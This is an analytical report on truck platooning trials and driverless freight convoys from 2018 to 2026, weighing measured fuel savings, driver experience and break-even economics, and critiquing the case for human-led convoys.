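In 2018 Germany ran EDDI, the first long platooning trial in regular freight service. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019), a report from the parent company of the haulier DB Schenker, describes how two MAN trucks carried freight at night between Munich and Nuremberg. Ten of the haulier's regular drivers took turns driving. The trucks drove 15 to 21 metres apart at 80 km/h, a gap of 0.7 to 0.9 seconds, and the following truck's steering and speed were both automated. The German government contributed about €1.86 million, according to MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry*.

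Britain's HelmUK trial was better designed for measuring fuel. It ran from 2017 to 2022 and cost £8 million, according to Transport Engineer's *No case for UK convoys*. Three identical DAF trucks covered more than 12,000 miles, mostly on the M5 and M6, according to the *HelmUK final report* (2022) by National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways. The trucks alternated between days of platooning at a gap of 0.8 seconds (19 metres) and days of driving with ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), usually at 1.6 seconds. A haulier choosing new trucks would also compare platooning with ACC, since ACC is already on the market.

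| Trial | Trucks and gap | Share platooned | Fuel saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDI | 2 trucks, 15–21 m | 50% of distance | Leader 1.3%, follower 3–4% | Identical truck using all available fuel-saving features |
| HelmUK, M5 only | 3 trucks, 19 m | 47% of driving time | 0.5% for the platoon | Same trucks on ACC |
| HelmUK, whole route | 3 trucks, 19 m | 37% of driving time | No reliable figure | Same trucks on ACC |

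HelmUK's trucks used 1.6 percent less fuel over the whole route on platooning days than on ACC days. On the M6 they used 4.2 percent less, although they platooned there for only 14 percent of the time. Traffic on the M6 had been slower on the ACC days, which made platooning look better than it was. The researchers therefore relied on the M5, where the 0.5 percent saving was too small to distinguish from no saving.

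The European Union's ENSEMBLE project, which ran from 2018 to 2022, tried to get trucks of different makes to platoon together. On 23 September 2021, trucks from seven manufacturers drove as one platoon near Barcelona, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology. Daimler took part, although it had given up platooning as a product. Because the event was a demonstration rather than a freight service, it did not show how much of a working journey trucks could spend platooning.

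ENSEMBLE's *Multibrand Truck Platooning* (2022) describes two systems. The first, which was driven on the road, had a responsible driver in every truck and a gap of about 1.5 seconds. It saved no fuel compared with ordinary driving, because trucks already follow one another at about that distance. The second, which existed only as a design, had a driver in only the lead truck and gaps of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds.

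A Dutch trial in the summer of 2022 showed that close following can waste fuel. *Final evaluation report on vehicle data* (Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues, 2023) describes 20 days of tests with two trucks between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) held the gap more steadily than a human driver would, but its small, frequent speed changes raised the follower's energy use. The designers had tuned the software for accurate control and safe failure rather than fuel economy.

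The most ambitious American trial never reached the road. California's PATH programme planned for the haulier Roly's Trucking to run platoons of three Volvo trucks over 1,400 miles between Rancho Cucamonga, California, and Fort Worth, Texas, with a fourth truck driving the route separately for comparison. *Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment* (Lu, Shladover and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned year of testing that would measure fuel use, drivers' alertness and the behaviour of nearby traffic. The trial would have answered many of the questions that track tests had left open.

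*Truck Platooning Early Deployment Assessment Phase 2* (2023), a summary from California's transport department, Caltrans, reports that the Federal Highway Administration stopped the project before it produced any results on distance platooned, fuel or drivers. On the new Volvo trucks, any use of the main brakes switched off the automatic engine control, so a driver would have had to switch it back on after every braking. Fixing this required Volvo and its brake supplier, Bendix, to change their hardware or software. The project team spent a year looking for another solution but did not find one.

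Caltrans concluded that adding new controls to a truck had become much harder than it was five or ten years earlier, because modern trucks depend on their makers' proprietary software. Manufacturers also wanted a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before ordinary drivers used even a Level 1 system. An independent supplier such as Peloton would also have needed truck makers' cooperation.

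### Where the savings went

Longer gaps removed much of the expected fuel saving. HelmUK's team planned to run at 0.5 seconds, but the trucks' braking varied too much for that to be safe, so they settled on 0.8. Their system also widened the gap when a heavier truck followed a lighter one. A full truck behind an empty one had to stay 1.4 seconds back, hardly closer than with ordinary ACC. ENSEMBLE's 1.5-second gap complied with existing law but eliminated the fuel saving.

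Adaptive cruise control (ACC) already provided part of the fuel saving. In a preparatory test on open roads, HelmUK's three trucks saved 2.9 percent with ACC at a 1.6-second gap, compared with driving alone. The benefit of platooning was therefore only what it saved beyond that, which would have been 4.1 percent with no interruptions.

Junctions were the biggest obstacle to platooning in Britain. Drivers joining a motorway need room to merge, and three trucks 19 metres apart leave little. The HelmUK team judged only 6 of the route's 60 junctions safe to pass in a platoon, and the trucks separated before the rest. The two followers slowed by 5 and 8 km/h to open the gaps, then drove up to 2 km/h faster than cruising speed to close them. At 2 km/h above cruising speed, the second truck needs about 34 seconds to close its gap from 38 metres to 19, and the third, which has to make up 38 metres,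 needs more than a minute.

Trucks burn extra fuel when they speed up to re-form a platoon. National Highways reports that the trucks had to stay together for 100 to 120 seconds to recover that fuel, and a typical spell of platooning lasted two to three minutes. Platooning for 47 percent of the time with a saving of 4.1 percent should have saved about 1.9 percent overall. The trucks on the M5 saved 0.5 percent, so breaking up and re-forming probably used up most of the gain. When the researchers left out the stretches around unsuitable junctions, the measured saving rose to 1.7 percent, and to 2.5 percent after a statistical adjustment for traffic, weather and other conditions.

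Each added truck roughly halved the number of junctions the platoon could safely pass, so the team estimated that a platoon of four or five trucks would save less than one of three.

Cut-ins disrupted platoons less than many people had feared. EDDI's trucks separated for a car less than once per trip on average, and more cars moved into a 21-metre gap than into a 15-metre one. Transport Canada's *Influences on energy savings of heavy trucks using cooperative adaptive cruise control* summarises track tests in which repeated cut-ins at a gap of 1.2 seconds made no appreciable difference to fuel savings. But cut-ins remain a safety problem. In HelmUK's track tests, the trucks did not reliably detect vehicles cutting in, especially motorcycles, so the drivers had to watch for them.

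EDDI's trucks separated more often for other reasons. The state of Bavaria, which issued the permit, required them to separate at motorway interchanges, roadworks and accident sites, in dense traffic and on slopes above 4 percent. They made four planned separations per trip, plus two safety manoeuvres when communication between the trucks failed. Each separation used about 0.1 litres of extra fuel. If a truck burns 30 litres per 100 kilometres, the pair saved about 2 litres on a 145-kilometre trip, after losing roughly 0.6 litres to these separations. The permit also banned platooning on wet roads, which ruled out about a quarter of the runs even though the autumn was unusually dry.

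**Hills** reduce the fuel saving even when the trucks stay together. On a level road at 65 mph, the fully loaded truck in the earlier fuel example needs about 150 kilowatts at the wheels, or about 5.2 kilonewtons of force. On a 1.5 percent downhill slope, gravity supplies all of that force, so the engine burns almost no fuel and reducing drag saves almost none. On a steep climb, the engine works mostly against gravity, so drag matters little. Trucks with different loads also climb at different speeds, which separates the platoon.

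EDDI's trucks also lost some of their fuel saving on hills, because they held a fixed 80 km/h while the comparison truck had satellite-guided cruise control that let it coast where the road allowed.

Traffic also reduces fuel savings, since a follower that keeps changing speed wastes some of what it gains from lower drag. Transport Canada reports that when trucks on a test track varied their speed between 89 and 105 km/h every 100 seconds, their fuel saving fell by about 1 to 2 percent. On the crowded M6, the HelmUK trucks could seldom platoon.

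Finding a partner was easy in the trials because the organisers sent the trucks out together. In ordinary business, two suitable trucks must be on the same road at the same time. DB Schenker found that about a quarter of its routes had at least two departures a day to the same terminal, and that these routes made up almost 40 percent of the distance its trucks drove. It expected that most of those trucks could leave together without much reorganisation. ENSEMBLE used a different measure and found that at least 15 percent of all trucks were already following another truck closely enough to use its system.

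Neither figure is the share of miles that trucks would actually platoon. EDDI's trucks were perfectly matched from the start and still platooned for only half the distance. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) pointed out that matching trucks from different companies is harder because drivers may not know where a competitor's truck is going, and it described services that would match trucks by starting point, departure time and destination. The lead truck saves very little, so its operator would also want a share of the follower's savings, but National Highways thought the sums were too small to justify a payment scheme.

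Different makes of truck could not link with one another. MAN, for example, wrote its own radio protocol for EDDI. If seven makes had equal shares of the market and each used its own protocol, a truck could link with only one in seven of the others. ENSEMBLE produced a common protocol, but only at the end of the period. In July 2022, National Highways expected a finished standard to take up to another two years.

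**The choice of radio** was also uncertain. Peloton, EDDI and PATH all used a short-range radio related to Wi-Fi, in a band around 5.9 gigahertz. In November 2020, the US Federal Communications Commission gave more than half of that band to ordinary Wi-Fi and chose a competing technology, derived from mobile phone networks, for vehicle communication in the rest. PATH's plan of November 2022 still specified the older radio. No trial measured the effect of this uncertainty, but a haulier who bought early risked having to replace the equipment.

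### What drivers thought

EDDI's drivers at first doubted the technology and expected more stress. According to Deutsche Bahn, all ten came to trust the system quickly, and most found driving the second truck relaxing. They rated the gap as comfortable more than 90 percent of the time, and preferred a short gap because fewer cars cut in. Nine of the ten would use platooning if their employer offered it. Researchers from Fresenius University of Applied Sciences recorded the drivers' brain activity and found no systematic difference between platooning and normal driving.

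On a quarter of trips in the trial, drivers kept following closer than the legal minimum of 50 metres after the platoon had separated, for an average of 12 minutes. This was risky because they were relying on their own reactions again. Better training or a distance alarm might prevent it.

These results come from ten drivers on dry roads, and no link lasted more than 30 minutes, so they provide little evidence about boredom or tiredness after several hours behind the same trailer.

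HelmUK's drivers were less enthusiastic, reporting a slightly higher workload when platooning, by about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, perhaps because they had to keep separating and re-forming. The team had planned to use DHL drivers, but their training was never completed. Some had expected more automation, the radio procedures between cabs were hard to learn, and there was a national shortage of drivers. Experienced DAF drivers replaced them, so the results may not apply to an ordinary fleet. Modelling also suggested that most drivers inside a platoon could not see roadside signs and would have to rely on the leader.

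In the Dutch trial, drivers found both adaptive cruise control (ACC) and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) useful. Hogema and colleagues saw some signs that drivers trusted CACC slightly less than ACC.

Drivers' workload also affects the economics of platooning. Some hauliers asked whether time spent following in a platoon could count only partly towards a driver's legal limit on hours, which would let trucks travel further in a day. HelmUK's results did not support this, and hauliers still had to pay a full wage to the driver in every cab.

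### A break-even sum

For each truck, the yearly gain from platooning is

gain = M·p·f·s·c − E − W

where M is the miles driven in a year, p the share of them in a platoon, f the fuel burned per mile, s the fraction of fuel saved while platooning, c the price of fuel, E the yearly cost of equipment and W the cost of waiting for a partner.

A truck that drives 100,000 miles a year and burns 0.15 gallons of diesel a mile uses $60,000 of fuel a year at $4 a gallon. If it platoons for half its miles, as in EDDI, and saves 4 percent of its fuel while doing so, close to HelmUK's figure for uninterrupted platooning, it saves $1,200 a year, or 2.4 cents per platooned mile. That is 2 percent of its total fuel, similar to the average saving of EDDI's two trucks.

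HelmUK's researchers estimated that equipment, training and subscription fees would cost about £3,000 per truck, or roughly $3,600 at the time. Spread over five years, that is $720 a year, which leaves $480 a year.

Waiting for a partner can easily use up the savings from platooning. Suppose a truck makes 200 trips of 500 miles a year with one partner, and a driver costs $30 an hour. The pair gains $4.80 per trip after equipment costs. If one driver waits ten minutes for the other, the $5 in wages exceeds the gain. This leaves out the cost of a late delivery or an idle truck.

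The gain is also small compared with what hauliers say they want. Most of the operators HelmUK surveyed would not consider an investment that saved less than 5 percent of fuel, and only 14 percent would consider one that saved 2 to 5 percent. The HelmUK researchers estimated that three trucks platooning on half of their trips, at a fuel saving of 2.6 percent, would save £8,550 in ten years, which is less than the £9,000 cost of the equipment.

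### Software, scale and dearer fuel

Supporters of platooning argued that these conditions would improve. Better matching software would raise the share of miles platooned, mass production would cut the price of equipment, and higher fuel prices would make each saved gallon worth more. The table shows the effect of each change on the same truck. The better matching case assumes platooning for 72 percent of the distance, the most that EDDI's route allowed. The cheaper equipment case halves the price, and the higher fuel price case uses $6 a gallon. The last row uses the 0.5 percent fuel saving that HelmUK measured on the M5.

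| Case | Fuel saved a year | Equipment a year | Left per truck | Wait per trip that uses up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $1,200 | $720 | $480 | 10 minutes |
| Better matching | $1,728 | $720 | $1,008 | 20 minutes |
| Cheaper equipment | $1,200 | $360 | $840 | 17 minutes |
| Dearer fuel | $1,800 | $720 | $1,080 | 22 minutes |
| All three | $2,592 | $360 | $2,232 | 45 minutes |
| HelmUK's measured saving | $300 | $720 | Loss of $420 | None |

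The defenders are right that the result can change, since all three improvements together would recover the equipment's cost in less than a year. But the table is based on trucks saving the full 4 percent while platooning, which junctions and traffic prevented in HelmUK. At the saving measured in HelmUK, even cheaper equipment and $6 fuel would leave only $90 a year.

Matching software can help trucks find platooning partners, but junctions still limit where they can platoon. DB Schenker's trucks already had partners and a night-time schedule, but the road and the permit limited platooning to half the distance. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* recommends strict limits on platoons on rural roads with one lane each way, which would further reduce the miles available for platooning.

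Scale matters more than the table shows, because more equipped trucks also mean shorter waits. Suppose 300 trucks an hour pass a point on a busy highway, and 2 percent of them can platoon. One of these comes by every ten minutes on average, so a driver who waits for the next one loses the whole base-case gain. If 10 percent can platoon, the average wait falls to two minutes.

Reaching 10 percent is difficult because the first buyers have the longest waits and the most expensive equipment. They also cannot count on selling the equipment with the truck, because few second-hand buyers would want it. National Highways therefore thought platooning had to pay for itself within the first year or two. In the base case it takes three years, even with no waiting. Large companies can avoid part of the problem by pairing their own trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that American researchers expected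 the most likely early users to be long-distance carriers of full loads and carriers running between depots.

Higher fuel prices most directly improve the economics of platooning, and at $6 a gallon the equipment pays for itself in two years. But they also increase the return on simpler devices. In the Canadian track tests, side skirts and boat tails cut fuel use by 7.1 percent on trucks driving alone, which need no radio link or shared schedule.

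All of these improvements affect only a small part of a haulier's costs. Fuel makes up about 20 to 25 percent of the cost of road freight, so using 2 percent less fuel cuts the total by half a percent at most. Drivers account for about a third. If the following truck needed no driver for its 50,000 platooned miles, the haulier would save about 830 hours of driver time a year at 60 mph. At $30 an hour, that is $25,000, about ten times what the pair saves on fuel. ENSEMBLE likewise found that only the version with driverless followers had a direct business case for fleet owners.

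## Convoys with fewer drivers, 2018 to 2026

Removing the driver from the following truck could justify a much longer wait for a partner. In the earlier break-even example, ten minutes of waiting used up the pair's gain from close following. An empty second cab would save $25,000 a year in wages, or $125 per 500-mile trip. One driver could then wait about four hours before the delay cost as much as the wages saved, though the equipment would also cost far more.

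The gap between the trucks also matters less when the following trucks have no drivers. Trucks must stay close together to save fuel, but removing a driver saves the same wages at a gap of 50 metres as at 15. A haulier could choose a gap that suits the trucks' brakes and accept that more vehicles would cut in between them.

The saving depends on how much of the route the trucks can drive together. In Germany's EDDI trial, the trucks were linked for only half the distance. With nobody in the second cab, a driver would have to be waiting wherever the link ended, so either the convoy has to stay together from yard to yard or the second truck has to be able to drive itself.

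### What an empty cab adds

In an ordinary platoon, the driver does almost everything the computer cannot, apart from emergency braking. A driverless truck must handle these tasks automatically.

A cut-in is the most common test. If a 16-foot car moves into the middle of a 50-foot gap, it has about 17 feet (5 metres) behind it. If the follower brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, until it is going 5 metres per second slower than the car, it needs about 12 seconds to open a 50-metre gap. In a crewed platoon, the following truck's driver can take over once there is some room. A driverless follower has to continue behind the car, which may brake, turn off or stay there for miles, while still tracking the lead truck.

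The following truck may also have to make room for cars to move in ahead of it. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure*, a University of Wyoming study, includes a design for a controller that opens a gap for an overtaking car. In one simulated case, the manoeuvre took about 31 seconds.

**Losing the leader** is harder to handle. The radio may fail, the leader may break down, or the leader may change lanes just before a car takes the space the follower needed. Two 70-foot trucks with a 50-foot gap need 190 feet of clear lane, and the leader's driver can misjudge whether there is enough room. The leader's trailer also blocks the follower's view, so if the leader swerves round a tyre in the road, the follower's sensors may first detect the tyre half a second before reaching it.

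A driverless follower that has to stop on its own from 65 mph needs about 19 seconds and 280 metres if it slows at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared. During that time it has to steer, find the shoulder and monitor the traffic behind it, even if it is stopping because of a fault in its own brakes or computer. It therefore needs duplicate steering, braking, power and computing, like a driverless truck that travels alone. If the leader kept going at 65 mph, it would be about 280 metres ahead by the time the follower stopped, and its driver would have to walk back along the highway to put out warning triangles.

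In normal running, the lead truck's driver makes the follower's job easier by choosing the lane and speed, reading temporary signs at roadworks and interpreting police hand signals. The follower can mostly copy the leader while the link between them holds, but it must make its own decisions if the link fails.

### The relay that ended in 2023

Locomation, a Pittsburgh startup, planned to run trucks in pairs with a driver in each. The driver in the second truck would rest while following, and the two would swap places when the first ran out of driving hours. Çetin Meriçli, its chief executive, told Heavy Duty Trucking that the follower was "technically a level-four truck" but that the human in front would handle the rare cases. This arrangement would let Locomation sell the parts of full autonomy that already worked.

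Locomation's relay was attractive because of the working-hours rules. US truckers may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty, so two drivers can normally provide 22 truck-hours, whether they drive separate trucks or share one. In the relay, both trucks could move for up to 22 hours, for a total of 44 truck-hours.

Hours-of-service rules count any time at the controls of a moving truck as driving, even when the truck steers itself, so a driver dozing in the follower's seat would still be using up hours. Time in the sleeper berth counts as rest, but it leaves nobody at the wheel, so the follower has to be a Level 4 vehicle. Locomation's plan therefore worked only if the company could show that its follower needed no supervision, which is the hard part of building a driverless truck.

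In Locomation's best-known public run, each of the two trucks still had an operator, according to AASHTO Journal's *Multi-State Coalition Tests Truck Platooning*. The trucks carried groceries more than 280 miles from a Pittsburgh food bank through Ohio to Detroit. Locomation sold its autonomous trucking business in 2023, according to Lockridge's *Truck Platoon in Operation on I-70* (2025).

### Japan, China, armies and mines

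In February 2021, three heavy trucks drove about 15 kilometres of Japan's Shin-Tomei Expressway at 80 km/h and about 9 metres apart, a gap of 0.4 seconds, with a driver only in the first. The government described the followers as unmanned, though safety staff rode in their passenger seats. The test showed that the control system could hold a very short gap on a real expressway, but the test was too brief to show how often a person would need to intervene. The government's later work on the same expressway focused on trucks travelling alone.

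In China, the self-driving company Pony.ai won permission in December 2024 to test convoys on expressways around Beijing and Tianjin with a safety driver only in the lead truck. In November 2025 it announced a design with four driverless trucks following one with a driver, and estimated that this would cut freight costs per kilometre by 29 percent. If drivers account for about a third of the cost of road freight, sharing one driver among five trucks would save four-fifths of that third, or about 27 percent, so the estimate allows little for the cost of the automation.

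The US Army wanted driverless trucks to reduce casualties rather than to save fuel, because supply convoys attract ambushes and roadside bombs. In 2018 it hired the truck maker Oshkosh to fit self-driving kits to its heavy supply trucks, so that one crewed truck could lead as many as nine others. Soldiers tried the trucks at bases in the United States. The first version did not become standard equipment, but in 2023 the Defense Department chose three companies to fit newer kits to the same type of truck.

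Private mine roads are the easiest for platooning because the owner controls access, so strangers don't cut in. In Western Australia, Mineral Resources developed automated road trains, each a tractor pulling three trailers that together carry about 330 tonnes of ore, and tested three of these road trains in a platoon. The company's main use for the technology is at its Onslow iron project, on a private road of about 150 kilometres to the port. The plan there is for each road train to drive itself. Once the road was controlled well enough for a driverless follower, the leader no longer needed a driver either.

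### Ohio's two trials

The two most closely documented American freight convoys of the 2020s ran in Ohio with a driver in every cab. In the first, the trucking company EASE Logistics used two Navistar tractors with a prototype from the German supplier Bosch on rural roads and highways. The state's *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) reports 11,486 miles driven with automation, 5,050 of them in a platoon, and no safety incidents. The software often had trouble starting or switched on and off early in a run, which left many very short recordings.

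EASE Logistics' *Ohio Rural Automated Project* gives larger numbers, with nearly 44,000 miles in all and more than 11,000 in platooning mode. The second figure matches the state's 11,486, so it probably counts every mile with automation switched on, including ordinary adaptive cruise control. EASE also estimated a fuel saving of about 10 percent. TRC, the Ohio test centre that took part, noted that nobody collected official fuel data, so the estimate is only the haulier's impression.

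Platooning ended automatically whenever a car cut in between the trucks. This response is reasonable, but it requires a trained driver in the second truck.

The second trial began in April 2025 on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis, using equipment from Kratos, a defence contractor. EASE Logistics' *I-70 Truck Automation Corridor* traces the system to a military "Leader Follower" design, meant to put fewer soldiers on dangerous supply and route-clearance missions. State transport departments then used it for trucks that carry a rear crash barrier and follow road crews. This may be the best job yet for a driverless follower, because the truck moves slowly behind people who can see it, and automation keeps a driver out of a vehicle that others run into.

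EASE reports that farms, forestry firms and energy companies also run Kratos convoys around the clock on short routes, with a driver only in the first truck. As Kratos's partner, EASE has an interest in presenting the system as proven.

On I-70, the following truck steered, accelerated and braked by itself, but both trucks had professional drivers. *Platooning with Ease on the I-70* (Arminas, 2025) describes the system as Level 2, with the second driver monitoring at all times. Four drivers had more than 250 hours of training. The team first mapped the route without automation to find places where satellite positioning failed, then ran empty trailers, then full ones. If another vehicle cut in, the follower slowed or stopped instead of handing over to its driver. Purple lights on the cabs showed the police that the trucks were linked.

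EASE gives the system's reaction time as 0.3 seconds, during which a truck at 65 mph travels about 9 metres. That is much shorter than a human driver's reaction time, but longer than the 0.1 seconds assumed in the earlier braking examples. The company's comparison with human drivers is unreliable because it assumes a truck can stop from 70 to 75 mph in as little as 180 feet, while the federal standard allows a loaded tractor 250 feet to stop from 60 mph.

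Kratos had planned to run "self-driving" platoons on round trips of 450 to 500 miles, according to Land Line's *Truck platooning operation coming to Ohio and Indiana* (2024). The actual round trip was 356 miles, and EASE stated that the trial would not test driverless mode, although the system was capable of it. In July 2025 a Kratos platoon also carried wheels and tyres along I-70 to a NASCAR race in Indianapolis. DriveOhio (2025), the state's transport-technology office, called this the first use of driverless truck technology in motorsport logistics, but that description does not establish that the second cab was empty.

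### The 319 gallons

Michael Roeth, who heads the North American Council for Freight Efficiency, wrote in his column *Trucking moves closer to autonomy* (2026) that two trucks drove a combined 24,422 miles in Ohio, platooned 40 percent of the time, and saved 319 gallons of diesel, worth about $1,200.

The miles are almost certainly those of EASE's Kratos trucks on I-70, although Roeth did not name the haulier and placed the trial on "rural Ohio highways", which sounds like the Bosch project. Roeth heard about the trial at the Indiana transport department, along with two other projects in the same programme, a driver-assistance test by the haulier Nussbaum and a demonstration by the driverless-truck developer Kodiak. DriveOhio (2026) describes both as part of the joint work with Indiana. The Bosch trial also had a different mileage and no official fuel data.

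If 24,422 is the total for both trucks, they drove about 9,770 linked truck-miles. Dividing 319 gallons by that gives 0.033 gallons per linked truck-mile, or 12 cents' worth of diesel.

That is implausibly good. Bremer and Failla's *Driving Change*, a 2025 presentation by DriveOhio and EASE, reports that the trucks averaged 7.86 miles per gallon unlinked and 8.88 linked, a saving of 0.015 gallons a mile. The table shows what different readings of the 319 gallons would imply.

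| Reading | Miles that produced the saving | Gallons saved per mile | Share of fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Roeth gives it | 9,770 | 0.033 | 26% |
| Each truck drove 24,422 miles | 19,540 | 0.016 | 13% |
| The saving counts all miles, linked or not | 24,422 | 0.013 | 10% |
| Bremer and Failla's mileage figures | – | 0.015 | 11% |

The highest saving for a whole platoon in the earlier tests was 18 percent, at a much shorter gap than freight trucks use. Someone probably applied the saving to all the miles, or counted one truck's distance as the total for two. By Bremer and Failla's figures, 9,770 linked truck-miles would have saved about 143 gallons.

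Even 11 percent is probably too high as an average for both trucks. DriveOhio reported that gain in July 2025 for the following truck, and lead trucks usually save little fuel. If only the following truck saved fuel, the total saving would fall to about 71 gallons.

The comparison was also uncontrolled. Only 63 percent of the route was on I-70, so the unlinked miles may include slower roads with more stops and starts. Differences in speed could distort the result too. By mid-2025 the trucks had platooned for more than 2,700 miles in nearly 50 hours, an average of about 54 mph. If they drove at 65 mph when unlinked, the drag and tyre figures from the earlier example imply that the lower speed alone would have cut fuel use by about 18 percent. HelmUK avoided much of this problem by making its comparison on a single motorway.

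The share of miles driven while linked is a more useful measure. Bremer and Failla reported in 2025 that the trucks were linked for almost 50 percent of each trip, and Roeth later put the figure at 40 percent. Since 63 percent of the route was eligible, the trucks were linked for about two-thirds to four-fifths of the eligible distance. That is a higher share than HelmUK achieved on its busier roads. But even if the following truck could have run without a driver while linked, it would have needed one for half the trip or more.

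The Ohio and Indiana project had an $8.8 million budget for several kinds of automation, and its later stages moved away from convoys. Land Line's *More automated trucks hit I-70* (2026) reported that the second deployment, in March 2026, was three Nussbaum trucks with driver assistance. By then the two states had already asked for bids to run Level 4 trucks. EASE had earlier used two linked trucks with two drivers. In October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026) reported that two separate trucks with no cabs or drivers were carrying freight between EASE's own sites in Marysville, under a multi-state automation project. Ten days later, a headline in The Blade, Toledo's newspaper, described the state's automation test as drawing to a close.

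### The case for a person in front

*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for keeping a driver in the lead truck. Much of the argument rests on places where snow covers the lane markings for part of the year, as it does around the University of New Brunswick in Canada, where the researchers work.

Supporters of convoys with a driver only in the lead truck argue that driverless trucks still struggle with winter and with rare events, such as odd roadworks or debris. Snow scatters laser signals and blocks sensors, and black ice looks like dry road. A truck that meets something it can't handle may stop on the shoulder, which creates a new danger. A driver in the lead truck can judge these situations for the whole convoy and is nearby if a follower breaks down, which matters most on remote roads with poor phone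 coverage and distant emergency services. The followers could carry the full equipment for driving alone, start in convoys, where the task is simpler, and drive without a leader once they had proved reliable.

Lu and colleagues reviewed 53 major truck crashes in North America from 2021 to 2026. They blamed the truck driver in 31 (58.5 percent) and other road users in 13 (24.5 percent). Mechanical failure and bad weather each accounted for less than a tenth. They use these findings to argue for automation, and then argue for a human leader, whom they call "not merely preferable but necessary" for the foreseeable future.

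The sample can't support strong conclusions, because its crashes come from official investigations and news reports, which favour spectacular cases, and there is no count of the miles that trucks drove without crashing. Some of the classification is also loose. The paper lists a Wyoming tunnel fire among the truck drivers' errors, although by its own account the fire began when a pickup lost control. It lists a rollover in British Columbia as illegal overtaking, but the headline of the news story it cites gives brake failure as the cause. Reclassifying both would lower the drivers' share only to about 55 percent, so the broad finding that people cause most such crashes still holds.

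The larger problem is that this finding supports a different conclusion, because the proposed convoy would still rely on a human driver to lead the other trucks. The 31 crashes include some in which drivers were tired or drunk, ran stop signs, or made an illegal U-turn on a Florida highway.

If a driverless follower made none of the errors behind those 31 crashes, a two-truck convoy would have roughly 29 percent fewer crashes per truck-mile than two ordinary trucks, because only one of its trucks would have a human driver. This also assumes that the leader's mistakes never involve the follower. Under the same generous assumption about driver error, a driverless truck travelling alone would avoid all 31 crashes, a fall of 58 percent. The crash review therefore gives some support for convoys over ordinary trucking, and more for removing the leader's driver as well.

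The case for a human leader has to rest on the claim that people handle rare events and winter driving better, and the 53 crashes provide no evidence for that claim. All of the truck-driver cases show people failing. Several happened on ice or wet roads, including a Michigan truck that slid across the centre line and a Texas truck that hydroplaned. Supporting the claim would require cases in which a driverless truck got into trouble that a person in front would have avoided, compared with cases in which the person caused the trouble.

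Following a human also does not prove that a truck is ready to drive alone, because the leader picks the lane and speed and the follower's own decisions are not tested. A developer could compare what the follower's computer would have done with what the leader did, which would be useful for training. But the comparison would show only where the two disagreed, not what would have happened if the follower had acted on its own decision.

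"Necessary" is also too strong for the roads where driverless trucks already run. Lu and colleagues themselves describe regular freight deliveries since 2025 between Dallas and Houston by trucks with nobody aboard, and they expect some driverless trucks in the Texas oilfields to work more than 20 hours a day. A human-led convoy has to stop when its leader has driven for 11 hours, unless it carries a second driver, as Locomation's would have.

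The argument for these convoys is much better on a remote northern road in January. A follower that can't see the lane lines can still track the truck ahead, few cars are around to cut in, and a breakdown with nobody nearby could leave a load stranded for hours. The I-70 trial was due to run through a Midwestern winter partly to learn how linked trucks handle that weather, but the released mileage and fuel figures do not show how the follower performed in snow.

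## Driverless trucks that travel alone, 2016 to 2026

When Daimler turned away from platooning in January 2019, it announced it would spend €500 million on self-driving trucks. A self-driving truck does not need a second truck to travel with or a radio standard shared with other manufacturers. It can also keep an ordinary following distance, so states do not have to exempt it from tailgating rules.

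A driverless truck that travels alone also saves more in wages than one that follows in a platoon. In the earlier example, a driverless follower that spent 50,000 miles a year in a platoon saved about $25,000. A truck that drives all of its 100,000 miles alone would save about $50,000. It could also keep going while a human driver had to rest. The developer Aurora runs trucks on a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). At an average of 60 mph, the trip takes ten of the eleven hours a person may drive before a long rest, but a driverless truck could refuel and head back the same day.

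A truck that travels alone is harder to automate than one that follows a human-driven truck, because no person in front chooses the lane or interprets a police officer's hand signals. But a driverless follower already needed duplicate brakes, steering and computers in case it lost its leader, so removing the lead truck added less work than it might seem.

### The companies that gave up

Otto, a San Francisco startup that Uber had just bought, sent a truckload of beer about 120 miles down a Colorado highway in October 2016 while the driver sat in the sleeper berth. Uber closed its truck unit in 2018. Starsky Robotics ran a truck for about nine miles on a Florida toll road in 2019 with nobody aboard, then shut down the next year because it could not raise more money.

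In December 2021, a TuSimple truck drove 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix with no one in the cab. Four months later, another TuSimple truck, with a safety driver aboard, swerved into a barrier. In October 2022, the board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, during an inquiry into the company's dealings with Hydron, a startup with Chinese backing. Federal agencies were also investigating. The truck maker Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple that December, and a year later TuSimple announced that it was leaving the US market.

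Embark had no comparable scandal, but it had almost no revenue when it went public in late 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In March 2023 it dismissed most of its staff, and the software company Applied Intuition then bought it for about $71 million. Waymo, Google's sister company, had plenty of money but set its truck work aside in July 2023 to concentrate on robotaxis, which it expected to find a market sooner.

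The surviving companies still spend far more than they earn. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026), though it had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. Kodiak, its main American rival, had $114 million at the end of September and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the next three months, according to Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). At that rate, Kodiak would run out of money around the middle of 2027 unless it raised more.

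### Who is in the cab

Developers use "driverless" even for some trucks that have a safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over, or an observer in the cab who has no duty to drive. Only some trucks in service have neither.

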